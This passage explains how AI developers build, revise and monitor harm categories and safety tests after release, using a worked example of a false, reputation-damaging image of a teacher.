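Comparing companies is harder, since each can define a harmful outcome differently. This problem predates the new method. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. It responds by running the same five benchmarks on 24 language models. A fixed set allows fair comparisons but gradually becomes less representative of how people use the products. A developer could keep one set of prompts and one grading standard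 unchanged for comparison, and revise a second set as new harms appear.

### Monitoring and revising the list after release

New harms usually appear once a product is in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses fixed tests for known risks, and monitoring and adversarial audits to understand behaviour beyond them. OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models, which lets it measure how common a problem is.

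Some of what a developer learns from one model can become a test for the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a test on cases that users had flagged, and mental health tests in which a simulated user puts the model under pressure. Unlike a fixed recording, a simulated conversation can change in response to the model's replies.

Monitoring also misses some risks. The recordings in OpenAI's voice tests come from users who chose to share them, and people who confide in the assistant at night may be less willing to share theirs. Emotional reliance develops over weeks, so a reviewer who reads one conversation may not notice it. The picture of the teacher causes harm outside the product, in a parents' group chat, and she may not have an account.

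The developer therefore needs a way for people who aren't customers to report harm. When the teacher complains, the team should first check whether an existing entry covers her case. If one does, the safeguard failed, and the team adds the case to that entry's tests. If none does, it drafts a new one:

- **Definition.** A realistic image that falsely places an identifiable person in a situation likely to damage their reputation.
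- **Outside the boundary.** An obvious caricature of a politician, or a picture of the teacher behind a cake stall.
- **Wanted response.** Decline to join the photographs, and offer to use an invented person.
- **Test.** Pairs of requests that use the same portrait with a damaging background and an ordinary one.

After adding a category, the team can run the new test on models it has already released to see whether the problem began with the latest one. It should record the date of the change, the reason for it, and how any older categories correspond to the new one. Otherwise, a fall in "violence" cases the next year could be mistaken for an improvement when cases were only moved to another category.

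The team should also remove or relax entries when the evidence supports it. If a year of monitoring shows that a block stops hundreds of art students for every abuser, the team can narrow it and watch whether complaints rise. Outsiders can check these decisions only if the developer publishes them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats incident disclosure as part of managing a model after release. In the teacher's case, the developer could usefully disclose what the safeguards had missed, how many other people the failure had affected and which entry had changed.
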